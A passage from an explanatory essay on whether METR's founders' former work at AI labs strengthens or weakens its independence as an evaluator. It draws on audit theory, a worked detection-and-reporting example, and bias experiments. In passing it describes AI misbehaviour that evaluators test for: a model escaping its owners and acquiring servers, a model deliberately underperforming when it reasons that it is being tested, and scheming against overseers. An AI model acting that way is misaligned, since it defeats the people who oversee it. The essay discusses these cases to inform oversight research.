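# Whether Former-Insider Founders Strengthen or Compromise an AI Evaluator's Independence

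## Who founded ARC and METR, and what independence means for an evaluator

An AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI company's models or examines its safety practices. Most of this work concerns the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), one of the most prominent evaluators, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that grew out of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The founders of both had worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them.

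METR now evaluates OpenAI, Anthropic and several of their competitors, and people disagree about whether its founder's past at the labs makes it more rigorous or more lenient. The disagreement became more pressing in October 2026, when a METR team began receiving employee-like access at one of the labs, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

### What evaluators do and why they need the labs' cooperation

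Beth Barnes, METR's founder, explained the method in episode 34 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. Evaluators start with a threat model, a story of how an AI system might cause a catastrophe. They ask what the system would have to do to cause it, and turn those activities into tasks that a computer can run and score many times. For instance, a model that escaped its owners and kept itself running would have to obtain computing power, perhaps by paying criminals for servers while a government tried to stop it. Evaluators can't let a model commit real crimes, so they substitute other tasks, and each substitution makes the test less realistic. The most realistic version might run for weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so evaluators also build shorter and cheaper tasks. They first run the model on a practice set and fix failures caused by the set-up rather than the model. Only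 then do they run the tasks that count.

An evaluation depends on the evaluator's judgement at every step. An evaluator who gives the model poor tools or weak instructions will underrate it, and a badly designed task may measure the wrong thing. Barnes recalled a research engineer from Anthropic who tried one of METR's tasks and scored nothing because he or she spent the whole time on an ambitious approach that failed. She told the story to show how hard it is to design tests, but it also shows that a lab's employee helped METR check its tests.

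Anyone can test a model to some extent after its release, but Barnes argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that this is often too late. Once a powerful model exists, someone may steal it or misuse it inside the company, and a company that has spent heavily on training will find it hard not to use the model. She wanted checks before a large training run begins, and warned against letting the gap between what labs have internally and what outsiders have examined grow without limit. She also pointed to OpenAI's o1, which wrote out long reasoning that OpenAI hid from outside users. If a model can reason at length that it is being tested and should do a mediocre job, an evaluator who sees only its answers cannot tell whether it is weak or hiding dangerous capabilities.

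Evaluators want unreleased models, hidden reasoning and internal records, and only the labs can supply them. METR's publication record reflects this dependence. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with the developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

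Labs have their own reasons to share information with a trusted outsider rather than publish it all. Anthropic explains that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator who receives such material has to keep it confidential. METR sorts the information it holds, including information about its relationships with labs, into six levels of confidentiality (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). A lab that doubts an evaluator's discretion or competence can refuse it access.

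### The founding of ARC and METR

Paul Christiano earned a doctorate in statistical learning theory at the University of California, Berkeley, and then ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to the profile *Paul Christiano* from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the now standard technique of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, according to Dmytro Sizov (2026) in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA. In *Announcing the alignment research center*, Christiano (2021) wrote on 27 April 2021 that he was working full-time on ARC, a new nonprofit for research on intent alignment, which aims at AI systems that try to do what their operators want.

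Barnes had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. According to METR's profile *Beth Barnes*, she worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on scaling laws, which researchers use to forecast how models improve with size and data. At OpenAI she helped set safety targets and checked code-writing models for signs of misalignment before their release, so she had already done a version of METR's work from inside a lab. She told AXRP that she had learned from her experiments with human debaters at OpenAI how badly people can misread a question, a problem she met again when designing tasks for models.

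Her evaluations team began inside ARC as ARC Evals. METR calls 2023 its first full year of operation, so the work probably started in 2022, and its list of evaluations begins with GPT-4 and Claude on 17 March 2023. The team announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC. METR's *Updates* record that on 4 December the team ended its incubation there, took the name METR and became a separate nonprofit. Christiano founded ARC, not METR, and his institutional connection to METR is through ARC.

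Barnes's title has changed more than once. In April 2024 she became head of research, and Emma Abele took over as executive director. METR's profile of Barnes now lists her as founder and chief executive. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times profile reprinted in The Star, lists her as co-founder and Chris Painter as president.

METR is small beside the companies it examines. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) compares METR's roughly 35 employees, a figure METR has given to the press, with thousands at Anthropic. Gyges also guesses that only a tiny fraction of the 35 work directly on evaluations. That looks too low, since METR's website names 25 technical staff and seven people in operations, besides its leadership and policy staff, although the technical staff also do general research. METR is growing, and in August 2026 it reported about $71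 million in new funding commitments over six months.

The mission, as METR states it, is to find and publish evidence about what advanced AI systems can do, what risks follow and how well the safeguards work. Its central worry is that people could lose control of systems broadly more capable than themselves. The work has spread well beyond tests of single models:

- METR published five reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports, or of sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026.
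- METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems with which Anthropic monitors its AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.
- For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).
- METR also investigated a hacking incident in 2026 that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

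In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, and that the science of evaluation came first. It added that any move into auditing would depend partly on whether labs were "keen to work with us in this capacity". Its website now lists accurate and impartial assessments of companies as its highest priority. That commitment is closer to an auditor's, and it raises the question of whether METR is independent of the companies it assesses.

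### Independence in fact and in appearance

An evaluator is independent in fact if its ties to the company it examines do not affect its judgement. It is independent in appearance if an informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect that they do. Financial auditing has long used the same distinction. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that gives an evaluator a reason to favour a particular finding. An evaluator can have such a reason without acting on it, so it may judge soundly even if it looks compromised. It may also slant its findings while appearing independent.

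Outsiders can seldom observe independence in fact, because they see only the published report and not the one that someone with no ties to the lab would have written. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote that it had sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. Careful and timid authors both do this, and readers who haven't seen the discarded drafts cannot tell which kind wrote the report, so they have to judge independence by the evaluator's ties to the lab.

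Those ties come in at least four kinds: money, employment, personal relations and shared beliefs. Disclosure forms commonly cover the first three. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, has required its grant investigators to list family, romantic partners, close friends, sources of financial support, prior employers and mentors wherever an "actual or perceived" conflict might arise, but the list has no separate category for shared beliefs.

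An evaluator whose staff don't work for any AI lab may still have financial ties to one. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, an AI research company, would be one of its embedded assessors, outside staff who work within the lab. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, a competitor partly owns one of OpenAI's assessors. Such a tie could make an assessor harsh as easily as lenient. Bak-Coleman adds that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

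An evaluator that takes no money from a lab can still have ties to it through employment. METR takes no payment from labs and refuses donations from their employees, but one evaluator on its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR accurately answered "No" to a question on a standard evaluator checklist about simultaneous work for the company under examination, and disclosed the talks elsewhere on the same page.

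An evaluator can have personal ties to a lab without receiving a salary or grant from it. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is Christiano's spouse. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, which a METR spokesperson told Curi was after the investigation had ended.

Of the ties an evaluator can have to a lab, shared belief is the hardest to pin down. A university scientist could have no funding from a lab, no job at one and no friends there, yet still agree with most lab safety staff that loss of control is the danger worth testing for. She may test for it rigorously and never think to look at anything else. But shared belief need not make anyone more lenient toward a company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the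 AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level.

One kind of tie can also turn into another. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who co-founded an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He has sold his opinion even though he never owned shares while working as an evaluator, and by Bak-Coleman's reading, no specific prompt on the checklist would reveal the conflict.

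### The two positions

The case for founders with a lab background starts with the access an evaluator needs to do its work. Labs will show unreleased models and internal records only to people they trust to understand the material and keep it safe, and former colleagues have a head start in earning that trust. The skills are also scarce, and people learn many of them by building and training frontier models. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise as well as independence, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends during training to share its trainers' aims. Someone who has worked at a lab also knows which documents exist, which questions the lab would find embarrassing, and which reassuring answers mean little. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people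 from the labs are well suited to judge what models can do. If they are right, excluding people with a lab background would leave less competent evaluators, whom a lab could fool or ignore.

The critics think this trust should worry the public. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to step aside, and that METR probably would too under such rules. The critics also think METR is less financially separate from the labs than it looks, because it accepts free use of the models they sell. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes evaluators, funders and labs as intertwined, with the same people moving among them. Evaluators in this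 position could favour the labs without lying, because people give old colleagues the benefit of the doubt, want to be invited back, and take for granted what their friends take for granted. And because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, METR risks more by being blunt than by being tactful.

### What evidence there is

Much of this dispute is about whether an evaluator finds a serious problem and whether it then says so plainly. Founders' experience at the labs could help an evaluator find problems but make it less likely to report them plainly. Theory can show when the benefit would outweigh the harm. Experiments and field data on auditors and regulators show how ties affect people in comparable jobs, though few of those people depend as heavily as AI evaluators do on the goodwill of the company they inspect. The remaining evidence comes directly from AI evaluators'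 disclosed ties and published reports, the work of evaluators without former-insider founders, and testimony from people on both sides.

The most informative test would give evaluators founded by former insiders and those founded by outsiders the same model, records and number of weeks. A third party would plant known problems and count how many each team found and published. Such a test would be hard to run because the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has only twelve members, and the labs choose whom to let in. If labs give more access to people they already know, a former insider's better findings might come from that access rather than from better judgement, and readers could not tell which from published reports alone.

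## How an insider background could raise or lower the value of an evaluation

Accounting's best-known definition of audit quality carries over well to AI evaluation. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined it as the "market assessed joint probability" that an auditor will discover a breach in a client's accounting system and report it, as quoted in Simunic and Stein (1986), *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring audit quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions. The other equates higher quality with greater assurance that a company's financial reporting is good. It allows for degrees of quality, whereas under DeAngelo's definition an auditor either reports a breach or doesn't.

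An AI evaluator can also report a finding more or less prominently, in the first paragraph or in an appendix. DeAngelo's cruder version is still useful because it separates finding a problem from publishing it. Let *d*, the detection probability, be the chance that an evaluator finds a serious problem that exists, and let *r*, the reporting probability, be the chance that it plainly publishes a problem it has found. The chance that the public learns of the problem from the evaluator is then *d* × *r*.

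The product measures only the value to outside readers. An evaluator that finds a flaw and tells only the lab may still get it fixed, so a high *d* does some good even when *r* is low. DeAngelo defines audit quality as "market assessed", meaning that it depends on what outsiders believe about the auditor, so independence in appearance is part of quality.

### How lab experience may help detection

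Some problems are hard for an evaluator to recognise without having trained a large model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests examining versions of a model saved partway through training, because a worrying tendency may rise and then fall sharply before the final version. Someone who has run such training is more likely to ask for those versions, and to wonder whether the tendency went away or the model learned to hide it. Charnock and colleagues also think evaluators need expertise close to a senior alignment researcher's to judge whether today's alignment techniques will work on stronger models, and few people acquire that expertise outside a lab.

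An evaluator also has to know what to ask, and whom. The people who run a lab's safety systems know things that nobody has written down, and Charnock and colleagues recommend learning these through interviews, demonstrations and attendance at meetings. They warn that staff may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. Staff may tell a former colleague more than they would tell a stranger, but an employee with a complaint about management may prefer not to confide in an old friend of the managers.

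Being trusted with secrets also raises *d*, but keeping them may weaken internal checks. METR limits which of its own staff know the most sensitive material. This makes leaks less likely, but probably also leaves fewer colleagues who could notice if someone softened a finding.

A founder supplies only part of these advantages. The rest come from the team, and an evaluator founded by professors can hire people from the labs. Former insiders keep their general skills and contacts, but their knowledge of a particular company goes out of date. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and little of what he knew about its internal systems can still be current.

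Evaluators can also make up for not having worked at a company by spending time inside it. METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring systems in its first embedded evaluation, and reported afterward that some of the weaknesses it found would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of the company's infrastructure. This is evidence for the value of access at least as much as for the value of a founder's insider career. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on designing third-party AI audits, notes that financial auditors similarly gain expertise specific to a firm as they get to know it, but also treats long tenure as a risk to their independence.

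### What may hold back a plain report

The international code of ethics for accountants groups the threats to an auditor's independence into five kinds, which Srivastava, Mock and Turner (2009), in *Bayesian and Belief-Functions Formulas for Auditor Independence Risk Assessment*, set out with examples:

- Self-interest, such as the prospect of a job with the client.
- Self-review, where auditors judge systems that they helped design.
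- Advocacy, where auditors promote the client's interests.
- Familiarity, through family ties, gifts or long association.
- Intimidation, such as a threat to replace the auditor.

Familiarity is the obvious danger for a former insider. An evaluator who respects a lab's safety staff may be reluctant to publish criticism that would damage the staff's standing in the company. An evaluator who believes the lab is more careful than its rivals may also hold back for the public's sake, fearing that a damaging report would send customers and talent to less careful competitors.

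The prospect of a job at a lab also affects evaluators who have never worked at one. METR competes with the labs for researchers, so a good evaluator's best-paid alternative is often a job at a company they evaluate. Labs will pay more to hire people who are better at finding problems. Skill therefore raises *d* but may also lower *r*, whether or not the evaluator gained it at a lab.

Refusing payment removes only some of the pressure on an evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of AI companies, says that an auditor's pay should not depend on the audit's results, but that an auditor might still believe it needs favourable findings to get future work or keep its access. The evaluator can feel this pressure even if the lab never threatens anyone, because it can imagine not being invited back.

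An evaluator with a reason to be lenient won't necessarily be lenient. Srivastava and colleagues borrow a model from the study of fraud, in which a biased report requires an incentive, an attitude that excuses it and an opportunity to get away with it. Integrity can overcome the incentive, and a second reviewer can remove the opportunity. AI evaluators have more opportunity than most because few people outside the lab can see the same records and repeat the work.

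The evaluator doesn't fully control *r*. If a contract gives the lab the right to redact specified kinds of information from the report, even a fearless author may publish less than they found. Charnock and colleagues want that right to be narrow, and want the evaluator to keep editorial control and tell readers whether a deletion affects the conclusions.

### Shared beliefs and the choice of evaluator

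So far *d* has been a single number, but an evaluator's chance of finding a problem depends on the kind of problem. A team that thinks mainly about loss of control may be excellent at catching a model that deceives its monitors but have almost no chance of noticing harm to users whose language nobody on the team speaks. Beliefs also affect *r*, because an evaluator who finds a problem but considers it trivial won't feature it in the report.

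An evaluator who shares the beliefs of the lab's safety staff will tend to miss what they missed. Suppose an insider finds six serious problems, five of which the lab already knew about, while an outsider finds three that are all new to the lab. The outsider has then made three new discoveries and the insider one. The insider may still do more for the public if the lab had kept those five problems secret, so the comparison depends on whether the problems a lab hides are more dangerous than the ones it doesn't know about.

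*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts diversity among the main strengths of third-party evaluation, since developers often come from demographic groups and places very different from those that AI harms most. An evaluator drawn from the same circle as the developers adds less of that diversity. Practitioners disagree on the empirical question of whether AI evaluators share the labs' blind spots.

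The selection of evaluators can lower the quality of published evaluations even if no evaluator changes their mind. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. If a lab invites only the three most charitable of ten sincere evaluators, each published report will be honest, but the reports as a group will be too favorable.

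A lab has competing interests when it chooses an evaluator. If it wants to fix its problems without embarrassment, it would like an evaluator with a high *d* and a modest *r*, someone who finds everything and is discreet about it. Critics fear that former insiders fit this description. But the lab also wants the public to believe a favourable report, and a report from an evaluator known to be agreeable would be worthless. This limits how agreeable an evaluator the lab can choose, provided that readers can tell agreeable evaluators from blunt ones.

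Companies can also control an audit after choosing the auditor. *Outsider Oversight* describes how HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit from the firm ORCAA, controlled its scope and handled the public communication of the results. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) finds that frontier AI companies similarly control the terms of an evaluation, whether they invite the evaluator or pay for one.

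A public body could appoint the evaluators instead. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) predicts that this would reduce conflicts of interest, but notes that privately run auditors without a public body's authority may get less access to evidence, and that the appointment process may cause delays. This arrangement should therefore raise *r* but may lower *d*.

### A worked example

Nobody has measured *d* or *r* for an AI evaluator, so these numbers are only illustrative. An insider-founded evaluator might have a *d* of 0.6 and an *r* of 0.8, while an outsider-founded evaluator, whose founders never worked at a frontier lab, might have a *d* of 0.3 and an *r* of 0.95. Multiplying *d* by *r* gives 0.48 for the insider and 0.285 for the outsider, so the public would learn of nearly half of the serious problems from the insider and fewer than three in ten from the outsider.

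The insider informs the public better than the outsider as long as its *r* exceeds 0.475, which is the outsider's product (0.285) divided by the insider's *d* (0.6). With these numbers, the insider could withhold half of what it found and still do better. Anyone who thinks former insiders are twice as good at finding problems should therefore tolerate a good deal of underreporting from them.

The result depends heavily on why the outsider's *d* is so low. Only training or hiring will help if the cause is inexperience, but a contract can change it if the cause is that labs show outsiders less. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and that a developer explain any refusal. If such terms raised the outsider's *d* to 0.5, its product would rise to 0.475, and the insider would need an *r* above about 0.79 to stay ahead,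 so an insider with an *r* of 0.8 would barely lead.

The table applies these figures to 1,000 models, of which 200 have a serious problem. It assumes that an evaluator never reports a problem that doesn't exist.

| Evaluator (illustrative) | *d* | *r* | Problems published | Found but not plainly published | Missed | Chance of a problem after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-founded | 0.6 | 0.8 | 96 | 24 | 80 | 11.5% |
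| Outsider-founded, less access | 0.3 | 0.95 | 57 | 3 | 140 | 15.2% |
| Outsider-founded, equal access | 0.5 | 0.95 | 95 | 5 | 100 | 11.6% |

The insider leaves the public unaware of 104 problems, compared with 143 for the outsider with less access, but it suppresses or softens eight times as many findings. This may explain part of the disagreement between METR's supporters, who count the problems that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and its critics, who count the ones that somebody knew about and didn't disclose. People generally judge concealing a problem more harshly than failing to find it, and one exposed case of concealment could discredit an evaluator's other reports.

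An evaluation team could try to combine the strengths of both backgrounds. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that where a long cooling-off period would leave too few experts, recent lab employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task while someone else leads the audit. If the specialist has a *d* of 0.6 and an independent lead has an *r* of 0.95, the product is 0.57, higher than either would achieve alone. But the lead has to learn what the specialist found, and if the specialist passes on only 80 per cent of it, the product falls to 0.456, slightly below what the insider achieved alone. Confiding in a colleague is easier than publishing, so the true figure would probably fall between 0.456 and 0.57.

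Better contracts might also raise *r* for former insiders, who have less to fear if the lab cannot end the arrangement over a finding it dislikes. The same contracts would then narrow both the outsider's disadvantage in detection and the insider's disadvantage in reporting, so a founder's career would matter less for each.

### What readers learn from a clean report

The last column of the table follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. A clean report can mean that no problem exists, that the evaluator missed it, or that the evaluator found it and didn't say so plainly. If *p* is the chance of a serious problem before the evaluation, the chance after a clean report is

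*p*(1 − *dr*) / [*p*(1 − *dr*) + (1 − *p*)].

With *p* at 20 per cent, the insider's clean report lowers the chance of a serious problem to about 11.5 per cent, and the less well-informed outsider's lowers it to about 15 per cent. But readers don't know the true *d* and *r*, so they have to use their own estimates. Suppose they accept the insider's skill but put its *r* at only 0.4. They will then multiply 0.6 by 0.4 and conclude that a 16 per cent chance remains. The insider's report reassures them slightly less than the outsider's would, even though the insider did better work. Their suspicion, which is mistaken in this example, has removed more than half of the reassurance.

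Simunic and Stein used the same formula to study the opposite mistake. In one of their cases, readers start with a 50 per cent chance that a company's accounts contain a material error (one large enough to matter). They believe the auditor's tests would catch 99 per cent of such errors, but the tests it performs would catch only 90 per cent. After a clean opinion, they put the remaining chance of a material error at about 1 per cent, when it is about 9 per cent. An AI evaluator with a better reputation than it deserves would mislead people in the same way. If readers put the insider's *r* at 0.8 and it is really 0.4, they will think the risk is 11.5 per cent when it is 16 per cent.

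According to Simunic and Stein, readers rely on an auditor's reputation because they cannot watch the auditor work and have no reason to trust the auditor's own description of it. Anyone can look up a founder's former employer, but not how many hours an evaluator spent trying to break a monitoring system. The founder's past is a reasonable rough guide when nothing better is available. An evaluator could give readers something better by publishing its contract terms and listing what the lab removed.

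This kind of suspicion should apply only to favourable reports. In a model without false alarms, any published problem is real, whoever publishes it. In practice, evaluators make mistakes and may exaggerate, so a harsh report is more persuasive from someone with friends at the company than from a known opponent. An insider-founded evaluator is therefore most credible when it criticises, and a lab that invites one hoping for a favourable report may get less public benefit than it expects.

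### Whether access biases every evaluator

If evaluators are lenient because they depend on labs for access, the founder's history may not matter. Anyone who needs a lab's permission to do their work has a reason to keep the lab happy, including a professor who has never met its staff.

Stock analysts face a similar choice. Lim (2001), in *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias*, modelled analysts who get better information from company managers when their earnings forecasts are favourable. A forecast's average squared error equals its squared bias plus its variance, so a small bias can reduce the total error if the better information lowers the variance enough. With invented numbers, an unbiased analyst with a variance of 9 has an average squared error of 9. An analyst whose forecasts are 1 too high on average, but whose better information cuts the variance to 4, has an error of 5. Data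 on individual analysts' forecasts fitted the model's predictions, and Lim concluded that a predictable optimistic bias may be rational.

This is some support for tactful evaluators, since the most accurate source may be slightly too kind. An important difference, though, is that an investor who knows an analyst's figures are usually 1 too high can subtract 1, while a reader cannot correct for a missing paragraph about an unsafe system without knowing that it is missing.

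AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research took a contract with Anthropic to get employee-level access to its models. He wanted to study scheming, in which a model deceives the people overseeing it to pursue its own aims. He asked for as little pay as possible and received no equity. The contract barred him from disclosing confidential information without written permission, and Anthropic's communications team reviewed his public description of the arrangement before he posted it.

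Greenblatt thought outside researchers with this kind of access could avoid some of the conflicts of interest that employees have, and could keep the lab from controlling how the public heard about the work. A critic replied that most of the conflict would remain. A researcher on a fixed contract may want another, one on an open-ended contract may fear losing it, and one with no contract may hope to get access later. All of them have a reason to hold back criticism. Greenblatt agreed that researchers who depend on model access have this problem in general, but he didn't think being a contractor made it worse. They still disagreed about how much conflict disappears when a researcher is neither an employee nor a shareholder. The critic thought this was mostly a matter of intuition and that they probably couldn't settle it.

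The critic's argument is sound, but it does not show how large the effect is. It also applies to outsiders, because hoping for access is enough to create the same pressure. Dependence on access did not stop Greenblatt from completing and releasing a project whose purpose was to show scheming in one of Anthropic's own models. But Anthropic staff had helped with the work and wanted research of this kind. A finding that the lab's leaders wished nobody had made would be a harder test.

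The pressure on an evaluator depends on how much it values access and how much a blunt report raises the chance of losing it. Former insiders may have more to lose if labs show them more, but they may also be less likely to lose it, if years of goodwill can survive a harsh report that would get a stranger shut out. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger. Only evaluators who need nothing from the lab, such as people testing models whose weights anyone can download, escape the pressure entirely, and they cannot see a company's internal systems. On this view, some leniency comes with a high *d*, and outsiders will become more lenient too once labs let them in.

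Access dependence doesn't account for the influence of friends and colleagues, which one Anthropic employee considered far larger than the influence of money. In an online discussion of a colleague's decision to accept Anthropic equity, the employee, who also held some, guessed that a decision such as living in Berkeley or San Francisco distorts judgement at least ten times as much as equity does. The employee had never noticed the value of the shares affecting any advice given inside the company. Someone else objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing a bias is weak evidence that it is absent.

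That objection counts against the whole comparison, which rests on one person's introspection, and a shareholder has an obvious reason to think that shares are harmless. The other half of the claim is harder to dismiss because the employee was admitting to a bias. If the claim is even roughly right, refusing the labs' money deals with the smaller part of an evaluator's problem, and a founder's former job is a poor measure of the larger part. METR's staff work in Berkeley, where a newcomer who had never worked for a lab could make the same friends within a year or two.

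## What experiments and field data show about overseers with ties to the overseen

The worked example used invented figures, but researchers have measured real ones in older professions, including accounting, pollution auditing, credit rating and bank supervision. Most studied overseers who later took jobs in the industry they had overseen. METR's founder moved the other way, from the labs to an evaluator, and far less research exists on that move. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments, where researchers assign ties at random, so any difference in judgement beyond chance must come from the tie.

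### How an assigned role biases judgement

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. They told half the auditors that the company in the case had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor considering investing in the company. The first group approved the company's accounting 29 per cent of the time and the second group 21 per cent. The gap is modest, but chance alone would produce one that large less than 4 times in 100.

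Being told who had hired them made these auditors more lenient, even though nobody paid them for a favourable answer and they never met a client or had to justify an opinion to one. They also had reason to be on their guard, since the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

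For a second experiment, the researchers recruited 112 people, mostly in their twenties, around two universities in Pittsburgh. In each group of four, a buyer and a seller negotiated over a fictional company, each advised by an agent. The agents also wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private figure came within $3 million of that. Despite this incentive to be impartial, the agents' private valuations favored their own side, averaging $17.6 million for sellers' agents and $9.8 million for buyers' agents.

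Moore and colleagues paid some agents a flat fee, tied the pay of others to the sale price, and offered the rest the prospect of more work from the person they advised. These differences had no statistically significant effect on the private valuations. The agents knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million on average, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

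The hope of future work did affect what agents told their clients. Of the agents hoping for more work, 17 per cent endorsed the client's own valuation without changes, compared with about half of those on the other two pay schemes. These more frequent changes are weak evidence of independence, because two thirds of them would have moved the figure further in the client's favour, for instance by telling a seller to ask for more. Similarly, a long list of recommendations to a lab is weak evidence of an evaluator's independence unless the lab would have preferred not to hear them.

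The third experiment, with another 112 people, varied how well the agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them and only exchanged paperwork, and some first spent a few minutes chatting about home towns and hobbies. Sellers' agents again gave higher private valuations than buyers' agents ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), and closeness made no significant difference. Agents who never met their clients leaned towards them by $1.4 million on average, and agents in the other two groups by $3.5 million, but with only 56 agents in all, the difference could have been chance. A few minutes of small talk is also a poor proxy for years in the same office, so the experiment gives little reason to dismiss concerns about friendships between evaluators and lab staff.

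In another experiment, accounting experts imagined having a client on one side of a dispute. Experts on the plaintiff's side estimated higher losses than experts on the defendant's side, according to the researchers' account in The Conversation, *Accountants are humans too*. The researchers expected a much greater effect with real, paying clients, but their experiment didn't test that.

The agents in Pittsburgh were asked to set their role aside before they wrote their private valuations, and the role still influenced them. This is some evidence that a former insider may carry an old loyalty into a neutral job. But the agents had taken up their roles that same day, whereas a founder may have left a lab years ago, and nobody knows how fast such a bias fades. The experiments are more directly relevant to whom evaluators think they work for now. METR partners with the developer on most of its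 evaluations, and an evaluator who thinks of the lab's safety team as the client will probably approve more often than one who thinks of the public as the client.

### Whether disclosure corrects the bias

METR discloses many of its ties, which could in principle let readers allow for them, but *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people generally discount biased advice less than they should, even when they know about the adviser's conflict of interest. Disclosure can also make the advice more biased. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict may feel morally free to exaggerate, and if they expect listeners to discount their advice, they have a strategic reason to exaggerate more.

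Disclosing a conflict of interest can leave the listener worse off. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an adviser who doesn't disclose a conflict overstates a value by 10, and the listener believes it. After disclosing, the adviser overstates it by 16, and the listener subtracts 4. The listener's estimate is now 12 too high instead of 10, and the listener may feel better protected than before.

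Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) studied these two motives, strategic exaggeration and moral licence, in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy asked whether a reputation to protect would keep advisers honest. Their advisers informed clients about the value of jars of coins and had a reason to talk up one particular jar. Deck and Tracy warn that compulsory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse, and suggest that disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

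The laboratory results are mixed. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge experiments in which feedback, sanctions and social norms reduced the harm from disclosure. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. People can discount advice from someone they know is lying, but it is much harder to know how far to correct the judgement of someone sincere who may have given old colleagues the benefit of the doubt.

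In the worked example, readers who were too suspicious lost much of the reassurance that a good report offered. These experiments suggest that trusting too much is the more common mistake among people told about a conflict of interest. METR's readers differ from these subjects, however, because they include critics who search its disclosures for problems and publish what they find. An evaluator who expects that scrutiny has less freedom to exaggerate than an anonymous adviser in a laboratory. Disclosure probably does more good by helping these critics than by helping ordinary readers adjust for bias.

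### What happened when auditors no longer depended on the audited

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules barred auditors from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and those who filed false reports could lose the right to work. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. An audit often cost less than taking the pollution readings would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

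Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and chose about half at random for a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants outside the reform paid about 24,000 on average.
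- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to these repeat readings earned more.

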